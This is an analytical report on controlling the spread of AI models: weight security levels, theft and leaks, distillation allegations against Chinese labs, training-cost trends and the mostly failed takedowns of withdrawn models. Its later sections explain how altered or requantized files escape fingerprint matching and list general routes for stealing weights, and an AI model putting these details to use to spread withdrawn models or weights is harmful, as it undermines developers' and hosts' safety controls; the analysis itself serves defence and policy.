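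After the shutdown, users still had any answers they had saved between 9 and 12 June. The letter bound only the company that received it, although the government also had influence over others. In the same month, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request.

Using this power may also weaken it. Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers called it a "kill switch" and said it strengthened the case for Europe to secure its own AI. A foreign business that fears another shutdown can instead run an open-weight model on its own machines, where a letter to the developer cannot stop it.

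### Guarding the weights

A government can shut down a model through its developer only while nobody else has a copy of the weights. Much current thinking about how to keep others from getting a copy comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the American research organisation RAND. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff from leading AI companies and six government security specialists, and reviewed the published evidence on computer intrusions.

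RAND concentrated on the weights because a thief who has them avoids nearly all the cost of developing the model. It put the cost of inference at less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

Weights are also easier to guard than some other secrets. An engineer can memorize a model's architecture, the way its layers fit together, but not the terabytes of weights in a leading model. Many employees need to use the model, but few need to read the file itself, so a company can have staff work through an interface that does not hand over the weights. It can also watch for unusually large transfers. The file's size makes the weights harder to steal, though it hardly slows copying once they are public.

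The study lists 38 attack vectors, or general ways of getting at the weights. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* sorts them into nine groups, including software flaws, stolen passwords, compromised suppliers, bribery, and armed break-ins. The researchers looked for a real case of each vector, though for a few they relied on experts who expected the method to become practical or knew of cases that were not public. They then asked experts how feasible each vector would be for attackers of different strengths and took a rough average. These estimates are informed judgements, and some experts disagreed strongly.

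From this work came five security levels, each defined by the attackers that a system should be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers the system should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy opportunities |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | The world's leading hacking organisations, in most of their standard operations |
| SL5 | The most capable of those organisations, in most of their top-priority operations |

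None of the security levels guarantees protection. At SL5, a developer could plausibly claim to stop most of the top-priority operations, but some could still succeed.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) begins to specify what developers would have to build to reach SL5, the highest security level. It comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with security engineers from AI companies, government and data centres. The preliminary draft, dated March 2026 and released in May, assumes an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts who are years ahead of public knowledge and can spend years and up to $1 billion on the attack. The group wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. It began with the measures that take longest, such as constructing buildings and redesigning chips.

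The draft would keep the weights in "weight enclaves", small groups of machines inside a larger network that has no connection to the outside world. Only software that the company has tested and approved may run there. Two authorised people must be present in the protected areas, and two people must approve sensitive operations on the weights. The rooms have shielding to keep electronic signals from escaping. The chips should keep the weights encrypted except while computing with them, which today's commercial chips do not fully do.

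Each enclave also has a physical limit on how fast data can leave it, to keep the weights in even if other defences fail. At one megabit a second, a file the size of Kimi K3 would take about 144 days to get out, which would give somebody a good chance of noticing. A limit this tight would be hard to combine with a popular public service. A service that produced a million tokens of text a second, at about four bytes each, would send out as much data as K3 contains in less than five days.

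This is a serious problem for selling access to a model at SL5. RAND assumed that leading models have to be constantly available online, whereas Thiergart and colleagues mainly consider a developer that uses its best model internally to automate AI research. In an earlier talk, *Security*, Thiergart (2025) listed whether inference could continue at all at SL5 as an open question. The restrictions would also make training harder. Large amounts of data would have to be moved between enclaves on encrypted disks, which could rule out training one model across several sites. The draft also leaves open whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without the government's help.

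### How well developers guard them

Outsiders can't easily check a company's defences, because publishing the details would help attackers. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of twelve developers and lists weight security among their common elements, but a policy doesn't show whether a developer has done what it promised. The best public evidence of what developers do comes from specialists' estimates and known failures.

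In May 2025 Thiergart guessed that most leading American developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. A few might have begun on parts of SL4, and some seemed to be much lower. About a year later, *Closing the AI Security Gap* put the leading companies at roughly SL3. It credited Anthropic with two measures close to SL4: allowing only approved programs to run and limiting outgoing data. However, Anthropic enforced the data limits through its network, while SL4 requires enforcing them in hardware. Both sources argue for more spending on security, so their estimates may be too pessimistic. If they are about right, developers can probably stop most criminals and many dishonest employees, but not a leading state that makes the theft a priority.

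The failures so far have mostly involved unauthorized access and exposed information, not stolen weights. In April 2026 an outsider tipped off Anthropic that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to get an API key. They used it to reach models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, which was then among the company's most capable. The route had been open for several weeks. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, and that nobody took any weights. The weeks without detection are worrying, but Anthropic could end the misuse once it knew. If the contractors had copied the weights, cancelling their key would not have stopped them from using the model.

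Even a closed model's weights may be stored outside its developer's own buildings, because there has to be a copy wherever the model runs. Anthropic, for example, also sells Fable 5 through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. In its security standard for its more dangerous models, Anthropic promises strong protection against most attackers, including corporate espionage teams. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that this has to include such teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Whether or not that criticism is fair, a government can easily find a few large hosts under contract, and in June they could be told to stop as quickly as Anthropic was.

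Nevo gives two reasons why companies spend less on security than would be best for everyone. Most of the harm from a theft would fall on other people, and a company that slows down to protect itself may lose to competitors that don't. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* accepts the second reason and therefore advises even a safety-minded company not to adopt SL5 alone, though it concedes that only SL5 would give real assurance. If that advice is right, any move to SL5 will probably require government action or an agreement among the companies.

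### Theft and public leaks

When someone steals the weights, the consequences depend heavily on whether they keep the file to themselves. A state that steals a model to get ahead of its rivals would lose most of the advantage by publishing it. A competing company has the same reason to keep the model secret, and it also wants to avoid being caught. Such a theft adds one holder, and there may be only two holders for years. A public leak starts diffusion, the spread of copies to people no single authority can reach.

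In the birth-death process, a secretive thief copies the file at a rate close to zero. That would normally make it easy to eliminate every stolen copy, but if the thief is a foreign state, the seizure rate is also close to zero. After a leak, elimination is hard because the copying rate is high.

Criminals are more likely than states to let a model spread, because they may sell it to several buyers or post it online. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* therefore considers SL3 appropriate for current models. SL3 offers little protection against the most capable states, but it should stop many of the thieves who would spread a model. SL4 and SL5 mainly defend against attackers who would probably keep the model to themselves.

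An exclusive theft can still do great harm, because the new holder may be an army or intelligence agency with the skill and computers to use the model fully. Thiergart points out that the holder can also remove the safety training. Exclusivity may not last, either. A state might publish a stolen model to ruin a competitor's business, or its own copy could be stolen. If each holder has a 10 per cent chance a year of leaking the file, the chance of a leak within five years is 41 per cent with one holder and 79 per cent with three. The early years of secrecy are still worth having, because a five-year-old model will probably be far behind the leading ones.

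A developer whose weights have been secretly copied first has to discover the theft. Nuclear inspectors can look for missing material, but the developer still has all its weights, so it must rely on records of who opened the file and how much data left the building. If the thief is an employee who hasn't yet passed the file on, laws against possession work almost as well as they do for a pistol, because police can seize his disks and perhaps recover the only stolen copy.

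Once a foreign state has the file, nobody is likely to get it back. The victim can still protect its next model by closing the gap the thief used. It can also tell its government, which can warn likely targets and respond with sanctions or prosecutions. Speed matters even if the thief has not yet used the model. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed a regulatory framework that counted the unauthorised removal of a covered model's weights as a "critical safety incident", whether or not any harm followed (Anthropic, 2026).

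RAND sees no value in securing particular copies of a model once it is public. It counted at least one irreversible leak of a leading model by mid-2024, citing Meta's LLaMA and a model from Mistral AI. After a leak, the developer can ask websites to remove the file, and should do so within hours. It still has its own copy and usually knows the model better than anyone else. If the danger is hacking, the developer can use the model to look for the software flaws that new holders are likely to find, and help the owners of that software fix them first.

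## How the capability spreads without the file

Even if nobody steals a model's weights, other developers can build models with similar abilities. They can train on the original model's answers, adopt the methods its developer used, or build an equivalent from scratch once training becomes cheap enough. None of these requires the weights file, so guarding it doesn't prevent them.

### Training on a model's answers

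Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. A developer distilling its own model can let the student see the score the teacher gives to every possible next token. An API customer usually gets only the finished text, but that is enough to train on. For a prompt *x* and an answer made of tokens *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on, the computer adjusts the student's weights to reduce

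−log *p*(*y*₁ | *x*) − log *p*(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) − …

where *p* is the probability the student gives to each token, given the prompt and the tokens before it. The total is small when the student would probably have written the same answer itself. The student ends up with different weights from the teacher's, so a search for copies of the teacher's file would not find it.

Distillation requires a student model that is already fairly capable, computers to train it, many well-chosen questions, and access to the teacher model. Anthropic restricts access from China, but its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes how Chinese developers get around this through services that resell access. One such service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the developers' questions with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

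In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of generating more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. None had responded when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic accuses Deepseek, Moonshot and MiniMax of stealing Claude's AI data*. DeepSeek concentrated on Claude's step-by-step reasoning, which can teach a student model how to reach an answer as well as what the answer is. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

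These are small amounts of data. If Moonshot's exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens, at about four bytes each, they would fill 27 gigabytes, less than 2 per cent of the size of Kimi K3. Under a limit of one megabit per second, they would take two and a half days to transfer, while K3's weights would take months.

Distillation copies a model only partially, because the student model learns only from the teacher's answers to the questions someone asked. Safeguards that block dangerous answers also keep them out of the student's training data, although general programming skill may carry over to hacking. Anthropic said in July 2026 that distillation can bring Chinese developers within a few months of the American frontier but cannot make them equal. The company wants the government to act against distillation, so it has an interest in the effect looking large.

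Distillers also need new answers from each new model, and the developer can try to cut off the supply, whereas someone who steals the weights can use them forever. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, argued in April that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up as detection improves.

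### The allegations about Kimi K3

On 22 July 2026, six days after K3's launch, Kratsios accused Moonshot of building K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable model. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reported that he defended ordinary distillation as vital to open innovation but objected to "large-scale, covert" distillation. Stan (2026) reported in *White House* that Kratsios also alleged Moonshot had used restricted Nvidia chips in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models".

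Moonshot AI had denied the rumours a day earlier. Huang Zhenxin, who runs its business with corporate customers, told reporters that K3 was not a distilled copy of existing models and that its improvement came from original changes to the architecture. Dean Ball of OpenAI, who was publicly attacking K3, conceded that distillation could not explain its performance. China also rejected the American claims and insisted that its AI industry had advanced independently, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026).

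*AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that several AI experts called the accusation political or reckless and complained that the government had offered no evidence. They also pointed out that a model's output is not under copyright. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, joked that the company must have trained a frontier model in 15 days, since Fable went public on 1 July and K3 launched on 15 July.

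Xian's dates leave out the few days in June when Fable was available before the shutdown. Moonshot had up to 37 days between Fable's first release and K3's launch, and Fable was available on about half of them. Even 37 days is probably too short to train a model with 2.8 trillion weights from scratch. But distillation can come at the end of training, as fine-tuning on a comparatively small set of answers, and that might take only days. The timing makes it very unlikely that Fable supplied most of K3's abilities, but Moonshot could still have fine-tuned K3 on Fable's answers, or have been using older Claude models for much longer.

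On 8 September, the US electronic intelligence, cybersecurity and federal police agencies (NSA, CISA and FBI) made a broader case in an advisory titled *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, and called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy. They also said Moonshot had used "significant Claude Fable 5 data" to train K3.

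The agencies list the models and skills that Moonshot supposedly targeted, but the entry contains no account records, sample prompts or estimate of how much the data improved K3. Elsewhere, they say DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, which cannot be right. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, months after R1 came out. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3, but then their dates are wrong. Their list for Moonshot also includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that Moonshot could query on its own machines.

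The agencies also wrote that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns, but they gave no direct evidence that the government had directed the campaigns, as SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out. A Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the allegations as an attack on China's AI development, and none of the six companies answered requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. On 30 September, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, as Ruberry (2026) reports in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

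Chinese developers probably sent American models enormous numbers of questions. Anthropic and OpenAI, which can see their own traffic, both report this, although they have an interest in the matter and outsiders cannot check their logs. The claim that Moonshot trained K3 on Fable's answers is based on statements by officials, who may have evidence they haven't published. Nobody has shown how much K3 gained from those answers. Finding out would require training K3 again without them and comparing the results, which only Moonshot could do.

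### Learning the methods

A rival who knows how a developer trains its models can get similar abilities without querying those models. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extend RAND's earlier study of weights to this kind of knowledge. They define algorithmic insights as techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper, such as a new architecture, a way of cleaning training data, or a method of improving a model after its main training.

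Insights are scattered across code, documents, messages and people's heads, while weights are stored in only a few places. The researchers consulted 20 specialists and identified 44 ways of stealing insights, most of them carried over from the study of weights. The specialists worried most about people, including employees who reveal something at a conference or over a drink. Some of the most valuable ideas are also the easiest to pass on. The central idea of the transformer, the architecture behind most of today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call, which a limit on how fast data can leave the building would not prevent.

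The main way to protect a company's methods is to let each employee know only the part they need. Strong protection would also restrict researchers' travel and everyday conversation, and would probably slow their work more than guarding weights does. A company that protected its methods as well as its weights would therefore give up some of the speed that put it ahead.

Unlike stolen weights, which are ready to run, a stolen training method is useless without chips, data and engineers, and it produces a new model that may differ from the original in many ways. But the thief can reuse the method for every later model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of a model's answers to improve the model. Anyone who had stolen this technique before it was published would have had no model to run, but could have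 made every language model they trained more useful.

Insights lose their value as other people discover them, which can take weeks or years. Many don't have to be stolen, because developers publish them. Moonshot described one of K3's main techniques, a way of passing information between layers, in a technical report in March 2026, four months before K3 came out. Methods for improving a finished model are often cheap enough for a small team to apply to weights that somebody else has published.

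### Building an equivalent model

A developer with no access to the original model or its secrets can wait until training takes less computation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed to bring a language model to a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a model that needs computation *C* today would need *C*/2^(*m*/8) after *m* months.

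A training run that cost $200 million, Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.5, would therefore cost $25 million two years later and about $3 million after four years, even if chips got no cheaper. Staff and experiments would add to that, and the trend may not have continued at the same pace since 2023. The newcomer's model would match the original on the tests both developers care about, but could be better or worse at anything else.

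RAND estimates that the computation leading developers use for training runs grows about fivefold a year. Combined with a threefold yearly gain from better methods, this makes their effective computation grow about 15-fold a year. If a follower uses the same methods with 1/*k* of the leader's computation, and both grow at the same rate, the follower trails by log *k* / log 15 years. With a quarter of the computation it is about six months behind, and with a tenth about ten months.

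In this crude model, a shortage of chips can keep a follower behind the leader for as long as the shortage lasts, but it cannot stop the follower from reaching the level the leader was at last year. If that level is already dangerous, even a permanent lead only postpones the danger.

### How long the lead lasts

The usual way to measure the lag is to count the time between the dates when a closed model and an open-weight model first reached the same score on a test. Epoch AI has done this several times, with very different results. More recent figures come from judgements and forecasts. For instance, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in November that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind their competitors.

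| Source | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Open and closed models, on individual tests | 5 to 22 months |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Open and closed models, by computation used in training | About 15 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Open-weight models and the best models, on an index combining many tests | About 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI, January 2026 | Chinese and American models, on the same index | 7 months on average |
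| Anthropic, July 2026 | Chinese and American frontier, with distillation | "A few months" |
| Ahmed, November 2026 | Chinese models and their competitors, as a forecast | Up to 9 months |

Estimates of the lag disagree partly because they compare different things. Some Chinese models are closed, and some open-weight models are American. Meta published many of the best open-weight models in 2023 and 2024, when Chinese developers were further behind. A lag in computation also need not match a lag in ability, because a developer with better methods can get the same score from a smaller training run.

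Subtracting dates can understate the lag. An average will be too short if it leaves out scores that no open-weight model has reached yet, because the lags for those scores are still growing. A student model trained on answers to test-like questions may also look closer to its teacher on tests than it is in everyday work. And the lag is usually measured from the date a company releases a closed model, although the weights may have existed for months by then. An estimate of how long secrecy has kept an ability from spreading should include those months.

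A model's estimated lag in months depends on how quickly the best score is rising. K3 launched three points behind the best score on the Artificial Analysis index, which would be a lag of three months if that score were rising by one point a month, but six months at half a point a month.

The gap may have begun to widen late in 2026. Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November, but missed that date partly because American companies had got better at blocking distillation, according to an unnamed source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). A US rule that took effect on 19 November limits Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in data centres abroad, and could push the release into 2027. Moonshot usually releases a major model about every six months, but it expects that interval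 to stretch to a year or longer if it loses all its overseas computing. Its next major model after K3 would then arrive in July 2027 or later instead of January.

If these reports are right, blocking distillation seems to have slowed a developer down, which is better evidence than the September advisory that distillation matters. But the reports come from anonymous sources, and outsiders can't easily tell whether a model is late because of blocked distillation, a chip shortage or something else. Z.AI also found a partial workaround. On 23 November it released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, and claimed that a new design let it match models three or four times as large.

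Keeping a model's weights secret probably delays a rival company with chips and engineers by three months to a year. Blocking distillation and limiting chips can lengthen that delay. Secrecy is a much higher barrier for a criminal group that could never train a leading model itself, but only until a capable developer publishes an equivalent model.

The capability can spread without the original file if just one other developer matches the model and publishes its own weights. If five developers each had an even chance of doing so within a year, and their chances were independent, the probability that at least one would succeed is 97 per cent. Real developers are not independent, and a chip rule that slows all of them at once lowers the odds. The odds would also fall if the leading Chinese companies stopped publishing their weights, but no American company can make that decision for them.

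## Taking down models that have been published

Developers sometimes publish a model's weights and then try to withdraw them. They can't recall files on other people's disks, so they use takedowns, each of which removes the file from one website. In every well-documented case since 2023, copies survived. A takedown may still deter people who would not search for another copy, and research on film piracy gives some idea of how much that matters.

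### LLaMA

On 24 February 2023, Meta offered LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, to researchers who applied for access and accepted a non-commercial licence. About a week later, a user of the message board 4chan posted a BitTorrent link to the full set of models. *Runaway LLaMA* reports that other people soon put the models on GitHub and Hugging Face, and that Meta filed takedown requests.

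One of these requests is public. In Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email*, dated 20 March 2023, a contractor for the company asked GitHub to remove a project called llama-dl. The contractor named only that project but alleged that all or most of its forks (copies made by other users) infringed Meta's rights to the same extent. GitHub therefore applied the notice to all 403 projects in the network, and had published the notice by the next day.

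One letter to a central host can evidently remove hundreds of copies at once. But llama-dl was a tool for downloading the weights, so taking it down removed a convenient way to get them without deleting the weights. The BitTorrent link had already been circulating for more than two weeks, and people were adapting the models to hardware they already had. One user ran the largest model on a single data-centre chip, and the programmer Simon Willison ran the 13-billion-parameter version on a laptop.

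In June, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who led the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023), asked Meta for its takedown notices and for the number of researchers it had approved. The number matters because any of those researchers could have leaked the files. The senators thought Meta should have known that the models would spread, since it had handed out the files with minimal protection.

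Meta had more influence over people who wanted to stay on good terms with it. A Stanford team that had fine-tuned LLaMA into a model called Alpaca held back the weights while it discussed their release with Meta. *Runaway LLaMA* points out the irony that bad actors would use the leaked model while conscientious researchers respected the company's copyright. In July 2023, Meta published the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download. Interest in the original then faded, so it is hard to know what a longer campaign of takedowns would have achieved.

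### Three withdrawals by Microsoft

Microsoft has withdrawn published models at least three times. The first was WizardLM-2, a family of language models that a Microsoft research group in Beijing released on 15 April 2024. Microsoft's Deployment Safety Board must approve models before publication, and tests whether they will, for example, create violent or disturbing content, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers* (2024). The group had skipped this step. Microsoft removed the models within hours, and the researchers apologised in a post reproduced by FavTutor for having "accidentally missed" toxicity testing. Several people had already downloaded the model, and they re-uploaded it to GitHub and Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test*.

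A few hours was enough time to copy WizardLM 2. Its largest version has 141 billion parameters, so at two bytes each the weights would fill 282 gigabytes, which takes about 38 minutes to transfer at one gigabit a second. In 2026, the research group's own Hugging Face page, *WizardLM*, listed no public models. But a user called alpindale still offered a copy of the largest version, *WizardLM 2 8x22B*, which was downloaded 9,808 times in one month.

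The withdrawal also made the model more famous. OctoAI, a company that sold access to models, had put WizardLM-2 on its service just before Microsoft pulled it. OctoAI described a surge of interest from Reddit users who presumed the model was toxic, and said many people were making copies. It then had Vijil, a testing firm, try 9,900 prompts on the model. WizardLM-2 scored 98.33 out of 100, against 89.46 for Mixtral 8x22B, the Mistral model that Microsoft had fine-tuned to make it. It did slightly worse than Mixtral on 50 adversarial prompts. OctoAI had a commercial interest in the result, and Vijil's test was not the one Microsoft had missed. Still, the result suggests that Microsoft drew attention to a model that may have been no worse than others already available.

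VibeVoice was a more serious case, because Microsoft withdrew it after people had misused it. The model turns text into speech, can imitate a voice from a short recording, and produces conversations up to 90 minutes long. Microsoft released it on 25 August 2025 and published the weights of a larger version the next day. Nine days later, on 4 September, it deleted the larger version from Hugging Face and the project from GitHub, according to PyPI's *VibeVoice* (2025), a page by someone who had saved both. AEmotion Studio's *VibeVoice* puts the removal a day later, but the PyPI page dates from 4 September.

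Microsoft said it had found people using the tool "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent". It first said the project would stay disabled until the company was confident that such use was no longer possible. That condition could never be met for copies on other people's disks, and Microsoft later dropped it. In the current statement, in *VibeVoice* (2025), Microsoft says only that it has removed the speech code. Even the official takedown was partial, because the same page still links to the weights of the smaller speech model.

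A user called aoi-ot re-uploaded the larger model the day Microsoft removed it, or the day before. AEmotion Studio copied that upload and restored the missing code from another group's copy. Someone else duplicated aoi-ot's upload on Hugging Face. In 2026 an account named VibeVoice was offering the model in a form that works with a standard software library, which makes it easier to use than Microsoft's original release.

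The most recent case is Mage-Flow, a small model for generating and editing images. Microsoft's *Mage* dates its release to 22 July 2026. About eight days later, its official Hugging Face pages had disappeared. Daily News' *Microsoft Removes Mage-Flow Models from Hugging Face* is a weak source and gives no reason for the removal, but M-vdBerg's *Mage-Flow* confirms that the original is gone. M-vdBerg had saved one of the six versions on or around 30 July and reuploaded it unchanged.

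Other people had copies too. Comfy-Org's *Mage-Flow* contains four of the six versions, converted for a popular image-making program, and the program's makers still publish instructions for running them in Comfy's *Mage-Flow*. Few people seem to want these copies. OsGo's full copy, *Mage-Flow*, was downloaded seven times in a month, and Comfy-Org's was downloaded twice. So a model can survive a takedown even when hardly anyone is interested in it, if a few people have already downloaded it.

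Microsoft was in a weaker legal position than Meta. Meta had never given the public permission to share LLaMA, so it could claim copyright, although it is unsettled whether weights qualify for copyright. Microsoft had released the largest WizardLM-2 model under the Apache licence, and VibeVoice and Mage-Flow under the MIT licence. Both licences let anyone redistribute the files. The Apache licence is explicitly irrevocable, and AEmotion Studio argues that the MIT licence also remains in force for copies of VibeVoice. The uploader of *VibeVoice 7B* on Hugging Face takes the same view and invites any rights holder who disagrees to file a copyright complaint. M-vdBerg offers to remove Mage-Flow on request. Since these copies stayed online, Microsoft has probably not tried to have them removed.

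### Image models on hosting sites

Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator that the company Runway released in 2022 with funding from Stability AI, was online for much longer than any of these. In December 2023, researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory found links to child sexual abuse images in its training dataset. One of them, David Thiel, wanted websites to stop offering older versions that people often used to generate abusive images. The aim was to make the model disappear from "all but the darkest corners of the internet", as Fortune (2023) put it. That goal is more modest than destroying every copy, and perhaps more realistic.

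The model stayed on Hugging Face for another eight months. In the month before its removal in August 2024, people downloaded it more than 6 million times, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024). Runway took the model down days after a researcher asked the company why it was still available. Runway called the removal a "planned deprecation" of research models it no longer maintained, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. Hugging Face said that it had not taken the model down itself.

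Civitai, a website for sharing image models, continued to offer Stable Diffusion 1.5 and hundreds of models derived from it. The company told IEEE Spectrum that it would remove the model only if there was evidence of misuse. The model also reappeared on Hugging Face, where flishh's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card* labels a copy as a mirror of the withdrawn original. Anyone looking for the model by name could therefore still find it on mainstream websites.

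In 2025, under pressure from payment processors, Civitai banned models designed to recreate the likeness of real people. Users had made pornography with these models without the consent of the people depicted. Users then moved more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Nobody has established what share of the banned models this was, or how many of Civitai's users followed them, so the ban could have cut use substantially even though thousands of files survived.

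### Models that did become hard to find

Takedowns probably fail less often than these cases suggest. People preserve famous models, and journalists write about withdrawals when copies reappear. If a little-used model vanishes for good, nobody is likely to notice.

Suppose, for illustration, that developers withdraw 1,000 models, 50 of them famous. If copies survive of 98 per cent of the famous models and 20 per cent of the others, then 239 models survive, or about 24 per cent. Somebody who heard only about the famous ones would put the survival rate at 98 per cent. A proper study would list every model on a large host on one date, check the list a year later, and search for copies of any that had been removed.

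The 70-billion-parameter version of WizardLM-2 does seem hard to get. Microsoft announced three sizes, and alpindale's page links to a copy of the smallest, with 7 billion parameters, but not to this one, the middle size. LLM Reference's *WizardLM-2 70B* lists the status of its weights as unknown and no company selling access to it. The most likely explanation is that Microsoft cancelled the release before anyone had uploaded the weights. If so, Microsoft never published the model, which is a reason to test models before releasing them but not evidence of whether takedowns work.

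The bias matters less for the models that most worry governments. A leading general-purpose model will be famous on the day it comes out, so taking it down would probably turn out as it did with LLaMA. But a specialised model, such as one for designing proteins, might have only a few dozen users, most of them scientists with a reputation to protect. A developer who withdrew it quickly and wrote to each of them might get every copy deleted.

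### What removal and blocking change for users

The simplest method is hosting removal, where a website deletes the file or the page that offers it. People who already have the model keep it, but newcomers have to look elsewhere. Hosting removal also disrupts programs that download the model automatically from a fixed address. After Runway withdrew Stable Diffusion v1.5, muhammad-mujtaba-ai warned other users in *runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 " taken down* that the old address no longer worked and told them to use another. A programmer can fix this by changing a line of code, but a program that nobody maintains may stop working.

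Search removal stops a search engine from listing a file but leaves the file where it is. It mostly affects people who don't already know where to look. Somebody with a direct link can still reach the file, and online communities pass links around. When Mage-Flow disappeared, its users soon shared the addresses of copies.

With site blocking, an internet provider refuses to connect its customers to a site, usually on the orders of a court or government. The provider can do this by not translating the site's name into the numerical address that computers use, or by dropping traffic to that address. The site stays online, so customers can still reach it with a virtual private network (VPN), which sends their traffic through a computer somewhere else.

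Site blocking is poorly suited to most copies of models. Because websites now encrypt their traffic, an internet provider can usually see that a customer is visiting Hugging Face but not which page. To block one model, it would have to block the whole site, including an enormous number of lawful models. Courts have ordered blocks mainly against sites devoted to piracy, which carry little lawful material. A block could make sense for a website that specialises in models for abuse. When models are shared over BitTorrent, providers can block only the sites that list the links.

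### Recognising a known file

A host that has removed a model can stop people from uploading it again by comparing each new file with a list of fingerprints. A common fingerprint, SHA-256, is a string of 256 ones and zeros calculated from a file's contents. The same file always gives the same string, and two different files will practically never share one. The host can delete the dangerous file and still recognise new copies from the stored fingerprint.

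Matching file fingerprints works well against people who upload exact copies. M-vdBerg publishes fingerprints for a copy of Microsoft's Mage-Flow to show that the files have not changed since the download, and Hugging Face could compare them with its own records in moments. But M-vdBerg left the field for Microsoft's original revision number blank, so an outsider without such records has to trust that the copy matches what Microsoft released.

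The same precision makes exact matching easy to defeat. Changing any part of a file changes about half of the 256 digits, so the new fingerprint looks nothing like the old one. PromptLayer's *stable-diffusion-v1-5-archive* describes an archive of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that contains one file identical to Runway's original and another with less precise numbers and some added labels. A check for the first file's fingerprint would miss the second, although the two models produce almost the same images. The added labels alone would have changed the fingerprint. Splitting the weights into files of a different size also changes every fingerprint, without altering the weights.

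Most altered versions exist for ordinary reasons, such as saving memory. One common way to compress a model is to choose a step size *s* and replace each weight *w* with the nearest whole number of steps, *k* = round(*w*/*s*). The computer stores *k* and uses *sk* in place of *w*. With a step of 0.01, a weight of 0.1234 becomes 12 steps, or 0.12. Each weight changes slightly, but the model behaves much as before. Comfy-Org offers eight-bit versions of Mage-Flow, and Hugging Face's *VibeVoice 7B GGUF for audio.cpp* does the same for the withdrawn speech model. On another website, emsi's *WizardLM 2* offers a four-bit version of WizardLM-2. Compressed and fine-tuned versions both escape exact matching.

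A host could instead look for files that are similar. Take the weights of the known model as a list *w* and those of the uploaded model as a list *v*, and calculate

similarity = Σ*wᵢvᵢ* / √(Σ*wᵢ*² × Σ*vᵢ*²).

The result is 1 if the lists are identical and close to 0 if they are unrelated. If compression adds random errors typically 10 per cent the size of the weights, the similarity would still be about 0.995. For two unrelated lists of a billion numbers centred on zero, it would typically be about 0.00003. Light fine-tuning should also leave the similarity high, so this method can catch many of the versions that exact matching misses.

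Checking whether an upload's weights resemble those of a removed model can also flag permitted models, which may be just as similar. WizardLM-2 is a fine-tuned version of Mixtral 8x22B, which Mistral published legally, and so are many other models. A host that rejected everything resembling WizardLM-2 would reject Mixtral as well. It could subtract Mixtral's weights from those of WizardLM-2 and the upload and compare only the changes, but further fine-tuning or merging would make these harder to match. A match also shows only where a model came from, so it can't rule out that someone fine-tuned the uploaded version to make it safer.

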